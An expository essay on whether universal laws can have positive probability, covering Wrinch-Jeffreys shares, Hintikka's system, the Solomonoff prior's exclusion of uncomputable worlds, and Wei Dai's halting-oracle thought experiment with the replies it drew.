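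In *Must the Logical Probability of Laws Be Zero?* (1973), Colin Howson argued that a universal law can have a probability above zero. The axioms of probability do not require a law's instances to be independent, or doubt about the next instance to fade as slowly as it does under Laplace's rule. Contessa, in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, challenges two of the three assumptions in the argument for zero probability. Mullins, in *Against Indifference*, blames the principle of indifference and argues that without it scientific theories need not have probability zero.

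The conclusion was also awkward for Popper. He held that a theory with more content is less probable, so scientists should prefer bold theories. Langtry points out that improbability cannot be used to rank laws by content if they all have probability zero. *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) finds that the measure of corroboration Popper proposed for assessing theories cannot be applied for the same reason.

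### Giving the law a share of its own

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed a repair around 1920, which is to give the law itself a share s of the prior. The example of the coin that may have two heads did this with a share of 1/10. If the other possibilities follow Laplace's rule, the likelihood ratio after n black ravens is n + 1, and

posterior odds = s/(1 − s) × (n + 1).

If the law's share is 0.01, its odds start at 1 to 99. A thousand black ravens raise them to 1,001 to 99, a probability of about 0.91. The probability that the next million ravens are all black is then also about 0.91, compared with 0.001 under Laplace's rule alone. One white raven reduces the law's probability to zero. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that the predictions are then the same as if the law had never had a share.

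They also consider replacing the law with a softer claim, such as "more than 99 per cent of ravens are black". If probability is spread evenly over the possible proportions of black ravens, this claim starts at 1 per cent, and observing 1,000 black ravens raises it above 99.99 per cent without reserving a special share for the exact law. But people can still ask about the exact law, and giving it a probability of zero means being certain that exceptions exist. The softer approach therefore works only if we stop assigning probabilities to sentences about "all" ravens.

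A black raven doesn't always favour the law that all ravens are black, even when the law has a probability above zero. Rathmanner and Hutter take an example from the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose we live either in a world with 100 ravens, all black, or in one with 1,000 black ravens and one white one, and each world has a million other birds. We pick a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the second world, where the law is false, so the black raven is evidence against the law.

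### Hintikka's system

In the 1960s the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka modified Carnap's framework to give laws a share of the probability. He first divided the probability among the possible answers to which kinds of thing exist, then applied a rule like Carnap's only within each answer. Two properties, being a raven and being black, define four kinds: black ravens, ravens that are not black, black things that are not ravens, and things that are neither. At least one kind must exist, which leaves 15 possible answers, and "all ravens are black" is true in seven of them. In one version of the system all 15 have equal priors, so the law has a prior probability of 7/15.

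Suppose that n observations have included every kind except a non-black raven. Either all four kinds exist, or only the three observed kinds do. The four-kind answer spreads its predictions over more possibilities, so the observations favour the three-kind answer. If the rule within each answer gives equal weight to every set of totals, the odds for the law are (n + 3)/3 to 1. After 1,000 observations they are about 334 to 1, a probability of 0.997.

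These odds depend only on the total number of observations, so another white sock supports the law exactly as much as another black raven. Some support from the sock is hard to avoid, a problem known as the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so evidence for one is evidence for the other, and a white sock seems to be an instance of the second. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the sock supports the law, but think the support should be negligible because ravens are such a tiny proportion of all things, so this version of Hintikka's system fails by their standard.

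Hintikka's general system adds to Carnap's λ a parameter α that controls the initial probability of laws. As α grows, that probability shrinks towards zero, its value in Carnap's system. Every law in Hintikka's system has the form "certain kinds of thing do not exist". Reading A cannot take this form, because it concerns the order of the observations.

### Priors over sentences

*A definition of degree of confirmation for very rich languages* (1956) reports that Carnap was often criticized for defining his probabilities only for languages far too simple for science. Hutter and colleagues work in higher-order logic, which can express ordinary mathematics. They assign a probability to every sentence, so that logical truths have probability 1 and the probabilities of incompatible sentences add. They then look for priors that meet two further conditions.

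One condition, from the logician Haim Gaifman, requires the probability that everything has some property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n named things have it. This rules out exceptions that have no name. The other condition requires a positive probability for every sentence that is true in at least one separating model. A separating model is, roughly, a possible world where any two properties or functions that the language can describe, if they differ, differ on something the language can name.

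Together, the conditions guarantee that evidence can confirm a law. Because a law implies each of its cases,

P(law | first n cases) = P(law) / P(first n cases).

Gaifman's condition makes the denominator fall towards P(law) as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1 if P(law) is positive. Hutter and colleagues also prove the converse, that any prior able to confirm every law with a separating model must meet both conditions.

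The conditions do not guarantee a positive prior for every consistent sentence. Suppose a language has only one name, a. The sentence "a is black, but something is not black" is consistent, because a thing without a name could be the exception. But Gaifman's condition makes "everything is black" exactly as probable as "a is black", so the sentence has probability zero. Hutter and colleagues show that some priors give every consistent sentence a positive probability. In a language like this one, such a prior violates Gaifman's condition, because it gives some probability to exceptions that no observation of a named thing could reveal.

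The proof that a prior can meet both conditions starts with a list of all the sentences that have a separating model, with one such model, or world, chosen for each. The world chosen for the ith sentence has a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true. No program can carry out this construction, because none can decide which sentences belong on the list. Each listed sentence's probability is at least the weight of its own world, but this minimum shrinks quickly, to about one in a million for the thousandth sentence.

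Reading A is the claim that there is a program whose nth output matches the nth observation for every n. It can be written as a single sentence in the language of arithmetic with one extra symbol for the observations. That sentence is true in some worlds where every number has a name and false in others, so a prior of this kind gives positive probability to both reading A and its denial. If some program produces all the observations, the probability of that program's law approaches 1 as observations accumulate, and so does the probability of reading A.

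### Why only countably many hypotheses can have a share

Whatever the prior, if at most one of a collection of hypotheses can be true, then at most countably many of them can have positive probabilities. This means that those with positive probabilities fit on a single list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Fewer than k of the hypotheses can have a probability above 1/k, because k such probabilities would add up to more than 1. We can therefore list the hypotheses with a probability above 1/2, then add those above 1/3, then those above 1/4, and so on. Each stage adds only finitely many, and the list eventually reaches every hypothesis with a positive probability, because every positive probability is above 1/k for some k. The proof adds only finitely many probabilities at a time, so it holds even for someone who, like de Finetti, rejects countable additivity.

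This limit supports a weaker version of Popper's claim. *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006) develops an argument that requires only some laws to have probability zero on any finite evidence. Some laws must have probability zero whenever the rival laws are too numerous to list. For example, the proportion of ravens that are black could be any number from 0 to 1. We can give a share of the probability to the exact values 1, 1/2 and 1/π, but not to every value. Rathmanner and Hutter favour giving a share to each number that a program can compute.

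The computable sequences fit on one list, so a prior can give each of them a probability above zero. It can still leave some probability for uncomputable sequences. It can give a positive probability to one particular uncomputable sequence, such as the list of answers to all halting questions. It can also give the uncomputable sequences a large probability as a group while giving each one zero, as happens with endless tosses of a fair coin.

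### How large the share should be

The limit doesn't determine whether a law should start with a probability of one half or one in a million, and that choice affects the law's later probability for a long time. If we use Laplace's rule for the alternatives, the probability that all ravens are black changes as follows.

| Initial share | After 1,000 black ravens | After 1,000,000 black ravens |
|---|---|---|
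| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

If the ravens stay black, all three probabilities approach 1. But for any given amount of evidence, some share is small enough to leave the law improbable, so eventual agreement can't justify one share over another.

Symmetry doesn't settle what prior a law should have either. *Resurrecting Logical Probability* describes the standard objection that different symmetry arguments give different priors for the same problem, and nobody has a principled way to choose among them. For a population of ten ravens, the systems in this section give "all ravens are black" three different priors. Equal weights for all 1,024 state-descriptions give it 1/1,024, equal weights for the 11 possible numbers of black ravens give it 1/11, and equal weights for "all black", "none black" and "some of each" give it 1/3. Basing a law's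 prior on how often past laws have proved true leads back to Peirce's problem of choosing a reference class.

Jeffreys based the prior probability of a law on its simplicity. He proposed writing each law of physics as a differential equation with whole-number coefficients and scoring its complexity as the order of the equation, plus its degree, plus the sizes of its coefficients. "This body stays where it is" scores 3 and "this body moves at a constant velocity" scores 4. All the laws with a score of m together receive a prior of 2^(−m). These scores depend on notation. A law that fixes a speed at 1 metre per second has a coefficient of 1 in metres but 100 in centimetres, which would cut the prior by a factor of 2⁹⁹.

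Part of the preference for simplicity can be justified without such a score. Fewer than a million rival hypotheses can each have a probability above one in a million, and only finitely many laws can be written in any given number of symbols. So in any notation, all but finitely many laws must have tiny shares, and sufficiently long laws must have smaller shares than any given short law with a share above zero. This doesn't determine the share of a particular short law such as "all ravens are black". Giving that law a share of 0.01 expresses a substantive opinion about ravens, because on the betting account it commits a person to paying at least 0.01 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next trillion ravens are all black. Anyone who thinks that price is too high should give the law a smaller share.

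## How universal induction excludes uncomputable worlds

Jeffreys could score only laws written as differential equations. In 1960 Ray Solomonoff, the American founder of the mathematical theory of program length, proposed a preference for simplicity that applies to any sequence of symbols. According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), he called a sequence simple, and gave it a high prior probability, if it has a very brief description, meaning a program that prints the sequence. His proposal led to the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every computable sequence. Predicting with this prior is often called universal induction.

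### Building the prior

Solomonoff's first idea was to give a probability of 2^(−N) to an object whose shortest description has N bits. But there are 2^N strings of N bits. If each described a different object, the objects with N-bit descriptions would have a total probability of 1 for every N, and the sum over all N would be infinite.

The standard construction avoids this by choosing programs at random. It starts with a universal machine, a Turing machine that can imitate any other if we put the right string of bits in front of the input. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes the version it needs, which reads its input once from left to right and can write output but never erase it. We then toss a fair coin for each bit of the input. Most inputs produce nothing of interest, but the chance that the input begins with one particular 10-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰. The prior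 probability of a string x, written M(x), is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. This comes to

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p that print x.

A program is minimal if cutting any bits off its end stops it from printing all of x. Without this condition, we would count the same program again for every way of adding useless bits to it. The sum cannot exceed 1, because no sequence of coin tosses can begin with two different minimal programs.

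We predict the next symbol by conditioning on the symbols seen so far, x, so the probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose only two programs print x. One is 10 bits long and prints 0 next, and the other is 13 bits long and prints 1 next. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. Infinitely many programs actually print x, but the short ones have most of the weight.

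Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Neth mentions two repairs: rescaling the probabilities, or treating the missing part as the probability that the sequence ends after x. The second leaves M unchanged, and the exclusions described below are exact for M.

The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. In an ordinary programming language, the program for endless 0s is shorter than the program for ten 0s followed by endless 1s. Neth points out that on a sufficiently odd machine the second program is shorter, and someone who used that machine could expect a 1 after seeing ten 0s. But the probabilities that two universal machines give a string can differ only by a limited factor. If one machine can imitate the other after reading a 50-bit prefix, it gives every string at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability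 that the other does. Levin proves the general result in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), a translation of his 1971 dissertation. A fixed factor cannot turn a positive probability into zero, so every universal machine excludes the same sequences.

### How it confirms that all ravens are black

Observations of ravens can be written as a string of bits, with 1 for a black raven and 0 for any other. Some short program prints 1s forever. If it has 20 bits, it contributes 2⁻²⁰ to the probability of every run of black ravens, however long, so the law "all ravens are black" starts with a probability of at least about one in a million. A program that prints a 0 somewhere stops contributing once the run of black ravens passes that point. The probability of the run therefore falls towards the total contribution of the programs that print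 1s forever, and the probability of the law given the run rises towards 1.

Wrinch and Jeffreys had to reserve some prior probability for the law, but universal induction already assigns some to every computable sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the law is still confirmed when the record includes white socks and other birds. The observations don't have to be independent, as long as they come from a computable probability distribution that never produces a non-black raven.

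The same reasoning limits a predictor's total log loss on any computable sequence. If a k-bit program prints the sequence, the predictor gives the first n terms a probability of at least 2^(−k), for every n. That probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each term in turn, so the total log loss is at most k bits, even if the sequence never ends.

Confidence in the law itself grows extremely slowly. A program that prints 1s until raven number 10^(10¹⁰⁰) and then prints a 0 is short, because that number has a short description. If that program is 40 bits longer than the one that prints 1s forever, doubt about the law stays at roughly one in a trillion or more until that raven appears. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that this doubt approaches zero more slowly than any computable function that approaches zero.

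The probability that the next raven is an exception falls much faster. After n black ravens it is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. Levin found that this is typically around 1/n, much as under Laplace's rule. But for most n it is far enough below 1/n that the sum over all n is finite, and a law can have a positive probability only if this sum is finite. Rathmanner and Hutter note that an exception is more probable after 1,000,000 black ravens than after 982,093, because a shorter program can output 1,000,000.

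A black raven can even lower the probability of the law, as in Good's example. Leike and Hutter imagine a prior with nearly all its weight on three possibilities. The first, with probability 1/2, is that every observation is of something that is neither black nor a raven. The second, with probability 1/4, is that every observation is of a black raven. The third, with probability just under 1/4, is that the first observation is of a black raven and every later one is of a raven that is not black. The law holds in the first two cases, so its probability starts at about 75 per cent. Seeing a black raven rules out the first case and lowers that probability to about 50 per cent. Leike and Hutter prove that such drops occur on every universal machine, and they argue that we should accept this and give up the principle that a black raven always supports the law.

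### What gets probability zero

Every finite string has a positive probability, because some program prints it, so the prior can exclude a sequence only in the limit. Levin's dissertation contains the exact result, which he credits to de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro. As n grows, the probability of a sequence's first n terms stays above some positive number if the sequence is computable and falls to zero if it is uncomputable, like the list of answers to all halting questions.

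A sequence is computable if the probability of its first n terms doesn't fall towards zero. Suppose the probability falls towards 0.10 instead, and is below 0.12 from the 500th term on. Two different strings of the same length that both continue the first 500 terms can't each have a probability above 0.06, because together they would exceed 0.12. The true continuation always has a probability above 0.06, so a program that contains the first 500 terms can find the rest by searching, at each length, for the continuation whose probability exceeds 0.06. It can't calculate the probabilities exactly, but it can approach them from below by trying more and more inputs, running each for longer, and adding up the weights of those that print the string. The estimate for the true continuation eventually passes 0.06 and no other estimate does, so the program can produce the whole sequence.

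Each uncomputable sequence has probability zero, but together they have a positive probability. One short program copies the rest of its input to the output. If this program is 15 bits long, the coin tosses that supply the input begin with it about one time in 33,000. The output is then a record of the remaining tosses, which is almost certainly uncomputable. The uncomputable sequences together therefore have a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁵.

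The Solomonoff prior gives a positive probability to the sequence of all observations being uncomputable, which is the denial of reading A. The prior is often said to assume a computable world, but this is false if "computable" is meant in the sense of reading A. The confusion may come partly from a common way of deriving the prior. Rathmanner and Hutter at one point assume that the world runs on a deterministic program of ℓ bits, give all 2^ℓ such programs equal probability, and let ℓ grow without limit. Reading A is certain for every finite ℓ but not in the limit, because the copying program then never runs out of bits to copy.

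The statement fits reading B better, since reading B requires only computable probabilities. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes Solomonoff's 1978 result that if the observations come from a computable probability distribution, predictions made with the prior converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. In a world of endless fair coin tosses, a person who uses the prior will eventually give heads a probability close to 1/2 and become nearly certain that the sequence is uncomputable.

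The prior can predict well even when reading B is false. If a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, no program can calculate the chance of heads to arbitrary precision, so reading B fails. But Laplace's rule, which is computable, learns the bias from the tosses. On any data, the prior's total log loss exceeds that of a given computable method by at most about the length of that method's program. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter 2007) claims that the prior performs well in uncomputable environments too. The loss bound is of little use where every computable method predicts badly.

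A halting oracle is such a case, and mixing its answers with chance events still leaves the probability at zero. Suppose that the odd-numbered observations are coin tosses and the even-numbered ones are an oracle's answers to halting questions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Uncountably many sequences fit this description, but their total probability is zero. If it were positive, we could give a universal machine random input, keep every second symbol of its output, and get all the oracle's answers with positive probability. But the machine and the filter together are another machine with random input, and by the argument about 0.06, no such machine can produce a particular uncomputable sequence with positive probability. So the prior excludes every world whose record contains a particular uncomputable sequence that a program could extract, including the world of Ord's flashing light.

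### Aliens selling halting oracles

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, a post to a mailing list, used a story to show what is strange about this exclusion. Aliens tell the people of Earth that some laws of physics are uncomputable and that they can manufacture halting oracles. They give away one sample and offer more for sale, but nobody may open the boxes. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people want to buy an oracle, but an artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. The AI reasons with the Solomonoff prior, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and concludes that the sample has answered correctly by pure chance.

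Dai concluded that the prior does not fully capture our intuitive notion of induction, because people would stop denying uncomputable phenomena if they saw enough evidence. Dai also considered wider priors, but these exclude still more powerful devices in the same way.

Even the AI would consider pure chance a poor explanation, because the probability of guessing n answers correctly is only 2^(−n). Moshe Looks suggested in a reply that the box might solve the halting problem only for programs up to S bits long. Dai estimated that the AI would give this a probability of about 2^(−S).

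The estimate uses the halting probability Ω, introduced by Gregory Chaitin, which is the chance that a suitable universal machine with random input ever stops. The first S bits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to S bits stop. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) explains the method, which is to run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one stops. Once the total agrees with Ω in its first S bits, no other program of S bits or fewer can stop, because adding its 2^(−length) would push the total above Ω. Those S bits are also incompressible, so no program much shorter than S bits can print them.

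Dai treated knowing these bits as equivalent to having the halting answers, which is slightly too strong, so 2^(−S) is an approximation. *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems* (2009) proves that the halting answers for programs up to n bits are not always enough to calculate the first n bits of Ω. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* settled the halting problem for programs of up to 84 bits on one machine, but this yielded only 64 exact bits of Ω.

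Dai thought that a person would give the box a much higher probability than the AI would, and that as S grew, the person's probability would approach a positive constant while the AI's approached zero. Even if tests had shown that the box was right about all programs up to S bits, the AI would give a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ that the box was right up to S + 100 bits.

### What a computable imitation costs

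The box could be an ordinary computer with one useful number stored in it. Chaitin (2006) explains how in *The Halting Probability Omega*. Suppose that exactly 412,806 of the first million programs on the list eventually stop. A computer that stores this number can run all million programs in parallel until 412,806 have stopped, then report that the others never will. Any number up to a million fits into 20 bits, so about 20 bits plus lower-order terms are enough to produce a million correct answers.

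This result is part of Barzdins's lemma of 1968. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states the lemma for any list of questions for which a program can eventually confirm every "yes". A program that is given n needs at most log₂ n + c bits to print the first n answers, where the constant c covers the fixed instructions. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* shows that the program can need nearly 2 log₂ n bits if it also has to work out where to stop. An imitation of the aliens' box doesn't have to stop at exactly n answers, so it can store the count for the next power of two, and the length of the stored number shows which power that is. By Levin's bounds, marking where the stored number ends adds at most about 9 bits for a 20-bit number, plus another constant.

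If we ignore these smaller terms, the Solomonoff prior gives n correct answers a probability of about 1/n. This agrees with Dai's estimate, because there are 2^(S+1) − 1 programs of up to S bits, so log₂ n is about S + 1.

The imitation is short but extraordinarily slow, since it must wait for the last of the 412,806 programs to stop. The second part of Barzdins's lemma shows that, for some lists of this kind, a program that has to finish within any computable time limit needs a number of bits proportional to n. The Solomonoff prior doesn't penalise running time, so the slow imitation counts as an explanation even of a box that answers within the hour. A prior that penalised slow programs could make an imitation much less probable, and each correct answer would then be stronger evidence for a real oracle.

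### A billion routine questions or thirty chosen ones

No number of answers could change the AI's mind, because its prior for a real oracle is zero. Suppose instead that someone gives a real oracle a prior of one in a billion and divides the rest of the probability according to the Solomonoff prior. A real oracle gives n correct answers with certainty, and the alternatives give them with probability about 1/n. The likelihood ratio is therefore about n, and

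odds of a real oracle = about n / 1,000,000,000.

If this person works through the list of programs in order, the odds become even after about a billion answers. At one question an hour, that takes about 114,000 years.

Routine questions are inefficient because a billion answers contain only about 30 bits that a computer couldn't have worked out. We can ask for those bits more directly with questions like "Do at least k of these n programs stop?" This is itself a halting question, because we can write a program that runs all n in parallel and stops once k of them have stopped. *On the Sizes of DPDAs, PDAs, LBAs* (2015) states the general rule that a halting oracle can answer any question about whether something exists if a program can check each candidate.

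With seven programs, the number that stop is between 0 and 7. We ask the box whether at least four stop, and it answers yes. It then answers no for at least six and yes for at least five, so exactly five stop. We learn which ones by running all seven until five have stopped. Each question halves the remaining possibilities, giving one bit, so thirty questions are enough for 2³⁰ − 1 programs, just over a billion. The thirty answers determine all billion routine answers, so a computable imitation can't produce them from many fewer than 30 bits. Their probability under the Solomonoff prior is therefore also about one in a billion, and the odds become even after 30 hours.

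| Routine questions | Chosen questions | Approximate odds of a real oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | even |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 40 | 1,000 to 1 |

These figures don't include the imitation's fixed instructions. If the instructions add 10 bits to its length, the odds become even after about a million routine questions or 20 chosen ones.

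After 40 chosen questions, this person is about 99.9 per cent sure that the box is a real oracle, and so at least as sure that it will be right about programs 100 bits longer than any it has covered so far. The AI has seen the same answers but gives the box a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of being right about those longer programs. They differ only because the person's prior that the box is an oracle was one in a billion and the AI's was zero.

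All these calculations assume that the observer knows the answers are right. A box that tossed a coin for each of the 30 chosen questions would also produce a string with probability about one in a billion under the Solomonoff prior. The answers therefore favour a real oracle only as far as someone can check them, which is harder for "never stops" than for "stops".

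## What the exclusion costs a reasoning system

The AI in Dai's story gives the existence of halting oracles a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. This may be harmless if the AI makes forecasts as good as those of a person who thinks halting oracles could exist, and acts on them equally well.

### The bound on log loss

Four years later, on another mailing list, Dai (2009) raised the question again in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, writing that there is no reason to assume, as the Solomonoff prior does, that the universe is computable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, replied that this misunderstands the prior's purpose, which is to do as well as any forecasting method a computer could run. Those methods include ones that reason about uncomputable things.

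The proof is short. The Solomonoff prior M is a weighted average of the probabilities that all computable methods give, so it can never fall below any single method's contribution. If a method Q has weight w, then for every string x

M(x) ≥ w × Q(x),

and taking logarithms gives

log loss of M ≤ log loss of Q + log₂(1/w).

A method's weight is about 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its program in bits. Suppose Q has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and gives some record of 1,000 symbols a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. Then M gives the record a probability of at least 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, so its loss is at most 400 bits, compared with 300 for Q. Even after a trillion symbols, M's loss is at most 100 bits more than Q's. The proof doesn't depend on where x came from, so it also holds for an oracle's answers.

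Someone convinced that the aliens' box is a real oracle still can't work out its answers in advance. The answers to well-chosen questions are incompressible, so over 30 of them she and the AI each lose about 30 bits, give or take a constant. Her belief starts to help when the answers can be used to predict something else. If the aliens hand over a second box and people ask it the same questions, she will expect it to agree with the first. But "the second box repeats the first" is a short computable rule. If the AI gives that rule a weight of 2⁻²⁰, it loses at most 20 bits more than she does, however many questions follow.

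A comment under Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes another such rule, which uses the box's answers to forecast when programs will stop. Once the answers are in the record, this rule is computable and the predictor can learn it. The ideal predictor hardly needs the rule, since it can run any program for any finite time, but a real machine with limited time might need it.

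Dai conceded that a computable human could not beat the predictor at forecasting, and asked about a human who used uncomputable physics to "start thinking uncomputable thoughts". The bound doesn't directly cover her. If the predictor also receives the oracle answers she gets from that physics, her way of using them is a computable rule, and the bound applies to it. If only she receives them, she has information the predictor lacks, and her success is weak evidence about either prior.

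### The designer's assumption and the system's belief

A designer who chooses the Solomonoff prior for Yudkowsky's reason assumes that every alternative she could build is computable, but she doesn't have to assume that the world is computable. She could consistently think there is a 1 per cent chance that halting oracles exist and still build a system that assigns them zero probability, because the bound holds whatever the world is like.

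The zero probability that the system assigns to an oracle may not be a belief. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a reading of the mixture as a practical way to pool forecasts, without assuming that any of the pooled methods is true. On that reading, the zero means only that no method in the pool assigns positive probability to the oracle's whole list of answers.

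But if a system acts by choosing whatever has the highest expected value, a possibility with probability zero has no influence on the choice, just as if the system were certain that it was false. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether an AI of this kind would be "good enough" without what people would consider correct beliefs. That depends on whether a small log loss guarantees good decisions.

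### A sequence that makes every guess wrong

In a computable world, the predictor makes a limited number of wrong guesses. Suppose it always guesses the symbol to which it assigns the higher probability. Whenever it guesses wrong, it has assigned the symbol that occurred a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to its loss. If a k-bit program produces the sequence, the total loss is at most k bits, so the predictor makes at most k errors in total.

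Dai's first counterexample was a being that uses a hypercomputer to simulate the predictor and always produces the opposite of its guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. Dai compared the predictor with the rule "always guess 0". If the predictor guessed 0 forever from some point on, the sequence would be all 1s from there. That sequence is computable, so the predictor would learn to guess 1. It must therefore guess 1 infinitely often. Each time it does, the symbol is 0 and the rule is right, so the rule's lead in correct guesses grows without limit.

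Yudkowsky replied that the log loss stays under control because the predictor's probabilities approach 50 per cent. A forecaster who always gives 50 per cent loses one bit per symbol. When the predictor gives the actual symbol a probability of 1/2 − s, it loses at least 2.88 × s bits more than that. If the fair-coin method has a weight of 2⁻¹⁵, these extra losses total at most 15 bits, so the shortfalls s total at most about 5.2. Although the predictor guesses wrong every time, over infinitely many symbols, the probability it gives the actual symbol is almost always very close to 1/2.

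Yudkowsky also objected that the example needs an adversary strictly more intelligent than the predictor. That's true, and any predictor with fixed rules fails on the sequence built against it, even one whose prior allows for halting oracles. Dai's sequence shows that a small log loss doesn't guarantee few errors in an uncomputable world, but a wider prior wouldn't necessarily have prevented the errors, since the adversary could simulate that predictor too.

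### Bets on numbers nobody can calculate

Dai's other examples use the Busy Beaver function, BB, which grows faster than any computable function. Suppose somebody believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct guess of 0 pays BB(101). The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100). Nobody knows either number, but BB(101) is provably larger, so the bet is worth paying 1 to make. Abram Demski, who had started the exchange by objecting that Solomonoff's prior assumes a computable universe, found it hard to see how someone could act on such beliefs without knowing the value of the bet. Dai answered that a decision needs only a proof that one option is worth more than another.

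This bet is less of a problem for the Solomonoff prior than it seems, because BB(100) is a single whole number. A program could store the table of the longest-running 100-state machine in about 1,700 bits and run that machine to get the number. The forecast "0 with probability 1/BB(100)" is therefore computable, even though nobody could tell which program computes it, and the predictor loses at most about 1,700 bits relative to that forecast. The exclusion can matter only in a series of bets that depends on more and more values of the busy beaver function.

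Dai then constructed one. The sequence consists of runs of 1s, each ended by a 0, and the lengths of the runs are BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. The first three lengths are 1, 6 and 107, and the fourth is vastly larger. In each round, a player who bets on 0 receives 1 if the symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise. A player who bets on 1 receives 2⁻¹⁰⁰ whatever the symbol is.

A person who knows how the sequence works soon sees that she should always bet on 1. She can't guess where a run will end, and the small payments during one of the later runs add up to vastly more than the single prize at its end. The predictor gives a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the run ending at any length with a short description in terms of the earlier runs, such as twice the length of the last one. It bets on 0 in those rounds and gets nothing. This happens in every run, so its total shortfall against the person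 grows without limit.

The log-loss bound still holds here, because it compares the predictor with computable forecasts. The person wins with a computable strategy, which she justifies by proving something about a sequence she can't compute. The predictor loses tiny amounts, in rounds that become vanishingly rare as the runs get longer. To address this, Dai offered a second version, in which each 0 falls at the first position that has no description of 100 bits or fewer in terms of the earlier ones. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ such descriptions, so the gaps stay bounded and the predictor loses money at a steady rate. But this version puts its 0s at exactly the positions to which the predictor assigns low probability, which makes it a slower form of the hostile sequence.

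Unlimited stakes are also a problem for decisions based on the Solomonoff predictor. De Blanc proved that if utilities can grow across hypotheses as fast as a function like BB, they grow faster than the hypotheses' probabilities shrink, so the sum that defines expected utility does not converge. Adding uncomputable hypotheses to the prior would not remove the terms that prevent convergence.

A more ordinary problem is that good forecasts don't guarantee good decisions. AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent, which uses an interactive version of the Solomonoff prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict only the results of actions it takes. If the AI in Dai's story blocks every purchase of an oracle, its record will never include what a purchased oracle does. The log-loss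 bound covers only that record, so it doesn't limit how much Earth loses by never buying one.

### Replies to the oracle story

Most people who answered Dai's original story in 2005 denied that the AI was making a mistake. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that for a finite mind, "uncomputable" is effectively the same as "uncomputable with my resources", since no evidence it could understand would distinguish them. He concluded that such a mind should give the two the same probability. Goertzel wanted probabilities to come from a mind's actual experience, as they do in Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS.

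Goertzel's equation of the two probabilities is too strong. Everything uncomputable is also uncomputable with limited resources, so the two can be equal only if there is zero probability that a process is computable but takes too long for this mind to compute. Such processes are surely more common than uncomputable ones. Goertzel's point about evidence is better. If no observation the mind can make favours one hypothesis over the other, their relative odds stay at their prior value, and the mind can predict equally well with either.

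Moshe Looks suggested that the box might handle only programs up to some size S, and wrote that this would be his best guess whether or not he used Solomonoff's prior. For large S, such a box would give the same answers as a true oracle to every question people could check.

Hal Finney, a computer scientist, defended assigning real oracles zero probability. He thought that a real oracle would have to contain an actual infinity, and that we disbelieve in such things because of mathematics, not observation. He doubted that any finite set of observations could overturn that disbelief. He found it easier to accept that the aliens were using a trick, which might take extraordinary but finite effort. He concluded that, for someone who accepts the Solomonoff prior, imagining real oracles is like imagining a formula that is obviously both true and false.

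That comparison doesn't work. The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable shows that no program can solve it, and Finney acknowledged that the proof assumes a finite process of computation. A box that gives the right answers by some other means would not be contradictory, because every halting question has an answer. Finney did identify a real difficulty, though. Once someone allows for such boxes, there seems to be no natural place to stop.

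### Wider priors

The simplest extension is to let the programs in the construction consult a halting oracle. A short program can then output the list of halting answers, so the list has positive probability. But these programs have their own halting problem, and the old proof applies to them unchanged. The extended prior assigns probability zero to a box that solves this second problem. Adding a second-level oracle leads to a third problem, and so on.

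Demski suggested Jürgen Schmidhuber's prior over generalised descriptions, in which a program may change symbols it has already written, as long as each one eventually stops changing. Such a program can describe which programs halt by first writing 0 for every program, then running them all in parallel and changing a program's 0 to 1 when it halts. Schmidhuber's prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its Solomonoff probability, so it never does much worse than Solomonoff's. It is harder to approximate, because no program can determine in general which descriptions settle, though Demski thought that a theorem prover could prove that some of them do. The prior still excludes a device that reports which descriptions settle.

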